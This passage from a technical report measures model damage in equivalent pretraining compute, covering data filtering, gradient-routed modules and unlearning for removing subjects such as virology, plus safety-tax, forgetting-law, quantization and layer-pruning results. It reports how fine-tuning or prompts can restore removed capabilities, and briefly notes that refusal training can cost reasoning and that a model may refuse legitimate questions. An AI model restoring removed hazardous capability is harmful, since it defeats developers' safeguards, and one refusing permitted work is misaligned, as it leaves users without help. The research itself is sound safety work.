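The 56-fold range comes from the training settings that Shilov and colleagues list. Their largest model trained for 9,689 steps, each on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 5.08 billion tokens. Their smallest trained on 0.68 billion. The paper's main text gives 3.7 billion tokens for the largest model, which would narrow the range to 41-fold, but 5.08 billion agrees with their stated rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Both filtering results are within either range.

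For gradient masking, rounding matters more than the short extrapolation. A penalty reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which is a slowdown of 67-fold to 200-fold. The slowdowns also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and Shilov and colleagues used a power law without an irreducible loss. If their text followed the law that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted to educational web pages, a reported slowdown of 100-fold would be about 82-fold, and the 20-fold and 25-fold slowdowns for filtering would be 26-fold and 31-fold. Gradient masking would still remove the most biology, but its slowdown would be 2.6 times that of strict filtering instead of 4 times. The same correction would raise gradient masking's penalty on general knowledge from 5% to about 8%.

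Rathi and Radford call their models compute-optimal but don't list token counts. The 890-fold range is based on an assumed 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio implied by their description of the classifier's training. With a 7000-fold slowdown, the largest filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters trained on about 430 million tokens.

The result depends on the slope of the curve below the smallest undamaged model, unless the undamaged series also included the 13-million-parameter model on the paper's list of architectures. A slope 20% steeper than assumed would give a slowdown of about 5,000-fold, and one 20% shallower about 12,000-fold. The safe conclusion is that the slowdown exceeds 890-fold, because the filtered model predicts medical text worse than the smallest undamaged model does. Even an 890-fold slowdown is about 30 times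 the slowdown from document filtering.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, yields several versions of a model from one training run. It adds a small MLP module to every layer for each removable subject. When the model trains on virology text, the main network and the virology modules run together. The modules always learn from this text, but the main network learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the experiments on real subjects). On ordinary text, GRAM sometimes switches on a randomly chosen subject's modules, so that the model works whether or not they are present. To remove virology, the developer switches off the virology modules.

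The table gives recovered fractions for the children's stories. Each model keeps at most one of the four special topics and is meant to lack the others. The last column shows the results after Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 passages from each removed topic to restore the capability.

| Method | Ordinary stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
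|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Data filtering | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Adapters added to a filtered model | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned copies of a filtered model | 87% | 103% | 72% | 81% |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |
| DEMix | 25% | 18% | 26% | 30% |

Recovery on the removed topic of alien stories is 77%, compared with 1% for biology, because stories about aliens use much the same simple English as other stories. A model can therefore predict most of an alien story without having read one. Data filtering leads to 78% recovery for the same reason. When a subject overlaps heavily with the rest of the training data, removal should be judged against a well-filtered model, and GRAM matches that result within the margin of error.

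Real subjects are easier to separate. Roland and colleagues also trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to data filtering on both measures. Roland and colleagues reported a recovered fraction of 30% on the removed subjects for an earlier form of the method, in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper.

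GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering when labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model with labels on only half of the training data, it recovered 60% on the removed subjects, while filtering and adapters both recovered 85%. On ordinary text, it recovered 96%, compared with 99% for filtering. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly trains the parameters that already specialize in Spanish. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to the same effect, but they haven't tested this directly.

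These fractions don't depend on extrapolation, because the results for removed subjects correspond to points well inside the undamaged model's own training run.

### How hard is it to bring the capability back?

The forget penalty measures how badly a model now predicts text about the removed subject. Someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it on that subject, and the penalty doesn't measure how long that would take.

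*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains why the two can come apart. Most unlearning methods make unwanted answers improbable at the model's current parameters, but an attacker goes on to change those parameters. For a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the attacker's loss L falls by roughly

η × ‖∇L‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the parameters. The current value of L doesn't appear in the formula. A model can therefore have a very high loss on biology and still be a few steps away from a low one.

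To measure relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an even mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. They also tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a finished model to turn its activations on the unwanted subject into noise. The last column below is calculated from their training settings.

| Method | Biology tokens needed | All fine-tuning tokens, as a share of pretraining |
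|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million | 0.5% |
| Weak filtering | 85 million | 3.4% |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | 3.6% |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 3.6% |

Restoring biology knowledge takes seven times as many tokens after gradient masking as after RMU. That is still only 3.6% of the pretraining tokens, although the model had lost 99% of its equivalent compute on biology. The model kept its general knowledge of English, and the fine-tuning text contains about 13 times as much biology per token as Wikipedia does. The 92 million biology tokens used for fine-tuning are about half as many as the unfiltered model read in its whole training.

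The number of tokens needed to relearn a capability also varies much less than the penalties do. Gradient masking gives almost no more protection against fine-tuning than weak filtering, even though its slowdown on biology is five times as large. Reversing it takes only 8% more tokens than reversing weak filtering, and no more than reversing strict filtering.

A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly, which would make gradient masking look more robust than it is. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they stopped early, when their general-knowledge loss matched the gradient-masked model's. The gradient-masked model relearned biology in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one. The gradient-masked model's loss fell faster at first, so some of its biology was probably easy to recover, but the later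 stages were just as slow.

Rathi and Radford found a case where the forget penalty and the relearning cost rank two methods in opposite orders. After RMU, their 1.8-billion-parameter model had a loss of 10.73 nats on medical text, about three times the loss after token removal. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give 11.5 nats, so any reasonable reference curve would put the recovered fraction close to zero. By that measure, RMU is the most thorough method in the paper. Yet the RMU model needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model to get back to normal, and two-thirds as many as the document-filtered one. Its loss dropped steeply within the first few steps of retraining.

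Roland and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have measured the effects of unlearning after training in equivalent pretraining compute. They tested MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on the unwanted text. On the children's stories, MaxEnt reduced the recovered fraction on the removed topics to 84%, and fine-tuning on 128 passages per topic raised it to 98%. The same fine-tuning raised the filtered models' recovered fraction from 78% to 87%. MaxEnt's retain cost was 4% on ordinary stories and 7% on the kept topic, but the margins of error are 7 and 8 points, so the true value may be zero in both cases. In the 800-million-parameter models trained on real subjects, MaxEnt left a low recovered fraction on the removed subjects, but fine-tuning again reversed most of the damage.

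Roland and colleagues fix the amount of fine-tuning and measure how much capability returns, whereas the other two groups fix the target and count the tokens needed to reach it. Fixing the amount makes it easy to compare methods within one model but harder to compare models of different sizes. In their experiments on real subjects, the attacker always has about half a million tokens per subject. That is about 22% of what the 50-million-parameter model would normally be trained on for the subject, but only 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, at least partly because the attack was relatively smaller.

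Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model until the attack succeeded and found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining compute. This share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Earlier studies found that this works against data filtering, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to work against gradient masking too.

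## Can the cost of safety fine-tuning be priced in pretraining compute?

Pretraining compute is a poor unit for measuring the damage from safety fine-tuning, because fine-tuning trains a model to give good answers rather than to predict web text. By the usual calculation, the smaller assistants in Alibaba's Qwen3 series retain the equivalent of only 12 to 23% of their base models' pretraining compute, but they score just one to five points lower than those base models on MMLU.

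### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the added burden of making an AI system behave as intended. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time, extra compute and lost performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety team, calls lost performance a performance tax and separates it from the cost of development and the delay before release. Equivalent pretraining compute could measure only the performance tax.

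*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021. The best-known early measurement came a year later from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained to follow instructions. According to Leike, its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most but not all of the drop.

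InstructGPT's training ended with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to prefer. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) isolated the loss of ability caused by this stage by comparing each model with its version just before RLHF, which could already follow instructions. Of the remedies tested for this loss, averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF worked best.

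Recent work has concentrated on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions for five epochs. They used two datasets: SafeChain, which has long reasoning before each answer, and DirectRefusal, which has the same short thought followed by a refusal every time. Accuracy below is the average over three tests of mathematics and science.

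| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Some of the decline may be a learned habit rather than lost ability, since every example taught the model to think briefly and stop.

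The tax also varied a lot between models. On the science test alone, fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by 1 point and that of another model, LIMO, by 8 points, and LIMO's rate of harmful answers didn't fall. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost less because a related model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so the text was already close to its own. If so, the tax depends on how much the safety data differs from what the model would have written.

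*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Researchers have tried to reduce it by improving the safety data or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a slight drop remains. All these studies report test scores, not equivalent compute.

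### Losses before and after fine-tuning

A good predictor of web text has to spread its probability over everything a writer might plausibly say next, while an assistant needs only one good answer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that RLHF models continuing their own text give their top-ranked token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with well below 0.7 for base models (pretrained models before any fine-tuning). Such confidence raises their loss on other people's text, where the next token is often one the assistant would never have chosen.

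Published losses for the Qwen3 models show how large the effect is. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities (the exponential of the loss) for base and fine-tuned versions on two text collections, WikiText-2 and C4. The perplexities for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model come from *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025).

The base models can serve as the reference curve. If they were all trained on the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to the number of parameters. The recovered fractions below are based on that assumption and on linear interpolation between neighbouring models on logarithmic axes. An asterisk marks a loss worse than the smallest base model's, where the fraction is extrapolated.

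| Parameters | WikiText-2 loss, base | WikiText-2 loss, fine-tuned | Recovered fraction, WikiText-2 | Recovered fraction, C4 | MMLU, base | MMLU, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.54 | 3.04 | 23%* | 22%* | 52.3 | 47.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.24 | 2.82 | 15%* | 22%* | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 billion | 2.07 | 2.62 | 12%* | 17% | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| 8 billion | 1.94 | 2.28 | 19% | 20% | 76.7 | 74.7 |

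The fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model predicts Wikipedia text worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter base model but scores 17 points higher on MMLU. Its recovered fraction would be about 79% if calculated from MMLU instead of the loss.

When Zheng and colleagues quantized the 4-billion-parameter base model, rounding its weights to 4 bits with a method called AWQ, its MMLU score fell to 69.2, about the same as after fine-tuning. But its loss on WikiText-2 rose by only 0.11 nats, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning. The recovered fractions are 58% for quantization and 12% for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning looks nearly five times worse in equivalent compute despite the similar MMLU scores.

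These figures also don't isolate the effect of safety training. Fine-tuning taught the Qwen3 models to follow instructions and reason at length as well as to decline requests, and the loss reflects the combined effect.

### Is the lost prediction real?

Some of the loss from fine-tuning comes from the model ranking possible next tokens less accurately. If fine-tuning had only made the model overconfident, it would still rank them in the right order, and a small correction to its output could repair the loss. Li and colleagues tested this by having Llama 2 models predict the last word of a story and counting the wrong words they ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 for the 7-billion-parameter base model to 10.0 for its RLHF version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter models.

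Li and colleagues then trained base and RLHF models further on the kinds of text used in the test, to see whether the RLHF models would regain their ability to predict it. The RLHF models still predicted it worse than the base models did. The researchers suspect the trade-off between acting and predicting is fundamental, because an agent that carries out a long plan has to make its own future text predictable, whereas a good model of the web has to assign probability to the many things other people might write.

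So a higher loss correctly indicates that an assistant has become worse at modeling web text, but few users want it for that. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) found that perplexity reliably ranked base models by their knowledge of a subject, but not fine-tuned ones. On the paper's own rank-based test, most models lost some knowledge in fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B declined in every subject, while Llama 3.1 8B lost less and occasionally improved.

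### Laws for forgetting

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it knew, and researchers can predict how much its pretraining loss will rise. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and scientific papers. The rise in pretraining loss followed

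ΔL = A·D_ft^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E.

D_ft is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining data mixed into the fine-tuning. The other letters are constants that differ by subject. Here E is the minimum damage, not the irreducible loss. Over 1,500 runs, the law predicted the loss after fine-tuning to within about 0.5% on average.

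For scientific papers from arXiv, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. Ten times as many fine-tuning tokens double the damage above the floor, and ten times as many parameters divide it by 5.5. The constant B is 544, so mixing in 1% pretraining data reduces this damage as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. In one run, that 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. Mixing in pretraining data helps most when the fine-tuning text is unlike the pretraining text. For example, with 30 million tokens of mathematics exercises, the smallest model's loss rises under the law by 1.82 nats without pretraining data and by 0.12 with it.

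Bethune and colleagues don't tabulate the losses before fine-tuning, so converting a rise in loss into compute requires a reference curve from another source. The table uses the Chinchilla law, which gives a reducible loss of 1.83 nats for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest. The results are rough and apply to fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers.

| Parameters | Pretraining data in the mix | Rise in loss (nats) | Recovered fraction |
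|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | none | 0.68 | 13% |
| 41 million | 1% | 0.22 | 48% |
| 1.27 billion | none | 0.11 | 37% |
| 1.27 billion | 1% | 0.07 | 51% |

With 1% pretraining data mixed into fine-tuning, both models lose about half their equivalent compute, even though the larger model's loss rises by only a third as much. In absolute terms, the larger model loses about 600 times as much compute. Bethune and colleagues estimate a larger drop for small models, up to 80% of their pretraining progress on arXiv papers, apparently even with 1% pretraining data mixed in. The Chinchilla law describes other models trained on other text, so its error could easily be large enough to explain the difference.

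Most of the larger model's damage may come from the learning rate rather than from forgetting. The floor E is 0.06 nats for arXiv papers, which alone would reduce the recovered fraction to 57%. Bethune and colleagues attribute the floor to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undid some of the benefit of the final decay. Even fine-tuning on only pretraining data would have this effect. A developer who lowered the rate again at the end could probably recover some of the lost 43%.

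An earlier law, from Kalajdzievski's *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024), measures how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's predictions, instead of the true next token. This can detect changes that ordinary scores miss. After he fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on only 67.2% of the questions, because it had gained some correct answers and lost others. The measure is sensitive to forgetting, but it suits safety fine-tuning badly because it counts every refusal the developer wanted as damage.

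### Other ways to set the price

Measuring the loss only on conversations, the kind of text an assistant is for, did not solve the problem when Li and colleagues tried it. On several collections of chats and instructions, the RLHF models still did worse than their base models. They did better only on text they had written themselves. The recovered fraction on that text would be above 100%, but this would not show that the model is good, because a model that had learned to repeat one sentence would also score above 100%.

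Benchmarks avoid the problem because they score answers rather than probabilities. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* uses them to calculate each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would be needed to get the same improvement without the technique. For InstructGPT, the gain is more than 3,900 times on following instructions and more than 130 times on a few language benchmarks, but there is no gain on many others. The fine-tuning took about 0.3% of pretraining compute.

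The 3,900 figure is the product of two gains. Training on example answers improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RLHF then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would. The paper warns that this overstates the gain, because RLHF optimizes for exactly those ratings. Making a base model larger also does little to improve how well it follows instructions, so almost any technique that helps will look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

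By this report's measure, a fine-tuned model's recovered fraction could be 12% on web text or 390,000% on instructions. The two figures come from different models, and their average would mean little.

Leike proposes instead measuring the tax as the extra compute the safer model needs at the time of use to regain its old performance. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers for a tenth of the questions and one for the rest, the tax is 30% (his post says 40%, which counts the four answers as additions to the usual one, not replacements for it). This measures something customers pay for. But it works only if extra attempts help, and they don't help when a model always refuses a legitimate question.

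### Comparing assistants with assistants

The measure would be fairer if the reference models were assistants too. A developer could take base models trained with different amounts of compute, give them all the same instruction training, and use their losses as the reference curve. The developer would then repeat the instruction training on the largest base model with safety examples added. Any extra loss would come from the safety examples, not from the change of objective. The test text would have to be something assistants can reasonably be expected to predict. Nobody appears to have published such a curve.

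A fine-tuned model's score might not always rise with pretraining compute. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and roughly matched the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A damaged assistant's score could then match two different amounts of pretraining compute, one on each side of the peak.

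Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. They tested this on models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each pretrained on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of C4. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, fine-tuning raised the loss on C4 more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect. With a large enough learning rate, the extra damage eventually outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. A lower rate delays that point, but the model may then learn less of the fine-tuning task.

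The pretraining learning rate may explain part of this, as with the damage from quantization. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so each had a different learning rate. The small models avoided that problem, but their learning rate decayed gradually, and quantization damage also grew with more data under that schedule. Springer and colleagues didn't find the reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so a reference curve for larger assistants may still be usable.

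Pretraining loss can still be worth measuring. Springer and colleagues used it for their small models because it is smoother and less noisy than benchmark accuracy, and it can reveal forgetting before any benchmark does. It is most informative for comparing two ways of fine-tuning the same base model when both mix in some pretraining data, since both models are then still learning to predict that text. If one of them loses much more equivalent compute, the developer has good reason to look for lost knowledge. But the percentage shouldn't be quoted as the amount of damage done by making the model safe.

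## How does the measure compare with loss differences and benchmark drops?

On a single model, the recovered fraction of pretraining compute ranks interventions in the same order as the raw rise in loss. The two rankings can differ when the interventions are on different models. Benchmark scores can give a different ranking from both even on one model, because damage that ruins a model's performance on some benchmarks hardly affects its scores on others.

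### Raw loss

Loss on a reference curve always falls as compute increases, so a higher loss always corresponds to less compute. A developer choosing between two ways of quantizing one model can therefore compare the losses directly, without a reference curve, as long as both are measured on the same text.

Loss differences and equivalent compute can disagree about which of two models is more damaged. Suppose an intervention adds 0.10 nats to the loss of Chudnovsky and colleagues' 344-million-parameter model, and another adds 0.05 nats to the loss of the stronger model in the Chinchilla example. The recovered fraction of compute is 60% for the first model and 30.5% for the second, so the first is less damaged by this measure even though its loss rose twice as much.

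Raw loss also understates damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of several models to 4 bits and tested them on factual questions without any documents to consult. In 33 of 34 comparisons between settings on the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more correct answers. But the two effects differed in size. On Qwen3-4B, one of the better settings raised perplexity by 10% and lowered accuracy on one set of questions by 23%.

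Part of that mismatch comes from the unit. A 10% rise in perplexity is a loss increase of 0.095 nats, which corresponds to a recovered fraction of about 61% on the curve through the Qwen3 base models used for fine-tuning above. The model has therefore lost about 39% of its equivalent compute, which makes the missing answers less surprising.

Changing the unit doesn't remove the rest of the mismatch. The lost facts were mostly rare, and a fact that none of the other models knew disappeared six to eight times as often as one they all knew. Ordinary text consists largely of common patterns, so rare facts have little weight in the average loss or in anything calculated from it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found the same with small models quantized to about 2 bits. Models with a larger rise in perplexity almost always lost more definitions of rare words, but two models with the same rise differed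 twelvefold in the share lost.

### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original's instead of with the text. If the original gives token *v* a probability p(v) and the altered model gives it q(v), then

KL = average over positions of Σ p(v)·ln(p(v) / q(v)).

KL divergence averages the log ratio of the original model's probability to the altered model's over every possible next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. The rise in loss averages the same log ratio, but only for the token that actually came next. KL and the rise in loss would be equal, on average, on text sampled from the original model. On other text, the loss can fall if the altered model predicts that text better, whereas KL is never negative. KL measures how much a model has changed, even if the change doesn't make it worse, while the recovered fraction measures only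 how much worse it has become. A second model trained from a different random start might therefore have a recovered fraction of 100% and still have a KL well above zero.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) distinguishes distance metrics from capability metrics and argues that a quantized model should be a drop-in replacement for the original. It also counts flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out when accuracy is calculated.

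The two kinds of measure gave opposite results in an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that rounding to 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.65%, which would put the recovered fraction above 100%, while 18.7% of the active latents in a sparse autoencoder degraded. The result needs some caution because the unquantized model had a perplexity of 459 under one protocol and 46 under another, compared with about 9 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on WikiText-2. Either the text was unusually hard or the test didn't suit the model.

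KL values are hard to compare across models. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often the most likely token changed. For small changes, that rate grows roughly with the square root of KL. This is because an intervention that shifts the model's token scores by a small amount ε changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to ε, while KL grows as ε².

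The constant in front of the square root varied more than fourfold, from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a KL of 0.01 nats, therefore, anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top choices could change. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, avoids most of this problem. The share of top choices that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

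Neither number measures whether the changes matter. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added controlled noise to models and found that benchmark accuracy held while KL stayed below 0.01, then fell roughly linearly as KL rose further. Given the spread Felicio found, a developer should recheck that threshold on each new model.

### Vaintrob's argument

*Dmitry's Koan* (Dmitry Vaintrob, January 2025) gives a more general reason to distrust shares of loss. An n-gram model uses a table to look up which tokens usually follow the previous two or three. It predicts far worse than even a very small transformer, yet it accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained network and a state-of-the-art one. Closing most of that gap is therefore not enough to explain a large language model.

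Suppose an n-gram model has a loss of 4 nats (an invented figure), uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 and the strong model has a loss of 1.94. The n-gram model closes 77% of the gap between uniform guessing and the strong model. By the Chinchilla law, an ordinary model would reach 4 nats with less than a millionth of the strong model's compute. That estimate is too far outside the range of any real fit to take literally, but it reflects how little the n-gram model can do much better than the 77% figure does. Loss recovered can similarly make a poor model look good when its baseline is deletion to zero.

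Vaintrob concludes that every interpretation holds only at some level of precision, and he proposes a way to set that level. From a series of weaker versions of the model, researchers would choose the one whose loss matches the level of interest and run the same interpretability experiment on it. They could then compare the behaviour of a model with a reconstruction spliced in to that of a naturally weaker model with the same loss.

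Vaintrob thinks training checkpoints are a poor source of weaker versions because a model often learns narrow habits before general ones. He would rather start from the finished weights and alternate steps of gradient descent with random noise until the loss settles at the chosen level. In theory, this removes memorized details first and keeps general mechanisms longest, because memorized details take a lot of information to store relative to how little they reduce the loss. The method takes more compute than fine-tuning but less than retraining.

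Vaintrob also suggests a natural unit for loss differences: the gap between a model's loss and that of a much stronger model. This gap underestimates the reducible loss R, which determines the recovered fraction. So the two approaches use nearly the same scale, but his would also test whether the two models behave alike. The essay reports no experiments, and he says loss may not be the best measure of precision.

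### How benchmarks distort damage

A benchmark score has a floor and usually a ceiling. On questions with four options, guessing gets 25%. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys keep even a perfect model below 100%. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* builds both limits into a curve for MMLU, fitted to five models:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.69 / (1 + e^(−0.80·log₁₀(C / C_mid))),

where C_mid is 2.48 × 10^22 FLOPs. The table uses this curve to convert a drop of three points into compute. The five models scored between 49% and 76%, so the first and last rows are extrapolations.

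| MMLU before | MMLU after | Recovered fraction | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 18% | 5.7 |
| 75% | 72% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 57% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 30% | 27% | 6% | 16 |

The same three-point drop can therefore reflect mild or severe damage, and when scores are near chance it may be only noise. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out models that scored less than five points above chance because the noise disturbed their fits.

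Sampling noise is also a problem in the middle of the range. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the score before the damage was exactly 75%, the recovered fraction could be from about a third to 96%. Giving both versions of the model the same questions narrows this range, because then only the answers that change contribute noise.

Accuracy also depends on thresholds. A multiple-choice answer counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, however small the margin. Damage can shrink that margin considerably without changing the score, until a wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. Accuracy on written solutions can fall sooner, because one error can make the result wrong. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finishes 37% of solutions without an error, and at 98% it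 finishes only 13%.

### Removing deep layers

The best-known case of a benchmark failing to detect damage is in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, by Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024). They deleted the block of layers whose output was most similar to its input, then repaired the join with a little fine-tuning on web text. MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until the team had removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and about 20% in Qwen models, then fell abruptly to chance.

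The loss measured after the repair, by contrast, rose smoothly from the first layers removed, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. Llama 2 70B also got worse at GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) as soon as any layers were removed, so there was early damage that the MMLU scores did not show. The loss gave no sign of the sudden collapse on MMLU, and neither would a recovered fraction, which is calculated from the loss.

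Gromov and colleagues describe the rise in loss as slow, but they plot it as a share of the loss from random guessing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a rise of 0.25 nats is 2.4% on that scale. In the Chinchilla example, the same rise would leave the model equivalent to one trained with 1.1% of the compute.

Later studies found that the result depends on how researchers ask the questions. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and deep layers caused large drops. In the earlier study, however, Llama 2 70B kept its MMLU score even when it had to reason in writing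 first. Differences between the models may explain the conflicting results.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily repair the damage either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that require written answers. To help the pruned models on GSM8K, they then trained all the parameters on solutions to the same kind of problem.

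| Model | Original | Pruned | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Accumulated errors in long answers don't fully explain this. When Shrestha and colleagues asked for only the first token of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, removing single layers near the middle of Llama still substantially lowered accuracy, so the pruned models had lost some of their ability to do arithmetic.

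### Can benchmark scores be predicted from loss?

For undamaged models, loss on one kind of text predicts loss on another quite well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints and found that the losses on two datasets x and y follow

L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses and K and κ are fitted constants. For benchmarks, they used the loss on the correct answer given the question. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the model's size, tokenizer or optimizer settings had little effect, and neither did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture. The law held even on a science exam where the Mamba model never scored above chance, so the loss showed progress that accuracy could not.

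This result supports a measure based on loss, but it doesn't cover every intervention. Filtering changes the pretraining data, so a model trained on filtered data should end up on a different curve. The study also didn't test changes to a finished model, such as quantizing or pruning.

Converting loss to accuracy is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, reversed direction or showed no clear trend. On a set of conversational questions, the training corpus that looked better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code. The 39% is a strict count, however, because it includes only tasks where the relationship was nearly a straight line after a simple transformation,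 and a smooth S-shaped curve can fail that test.

Another difficulty is that the questions in one benchmark become solvable at different amounts of compute, so the overall score mixes several curves (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*). The researchers sorted questions by difficulty, extrapolated only the groups with a clear trend, and predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55%.

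Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic about skipping the loss altogether. In 130 training experiments with up to 17 billion parameters, accuracy Q followed

−ln Q = A / C^α

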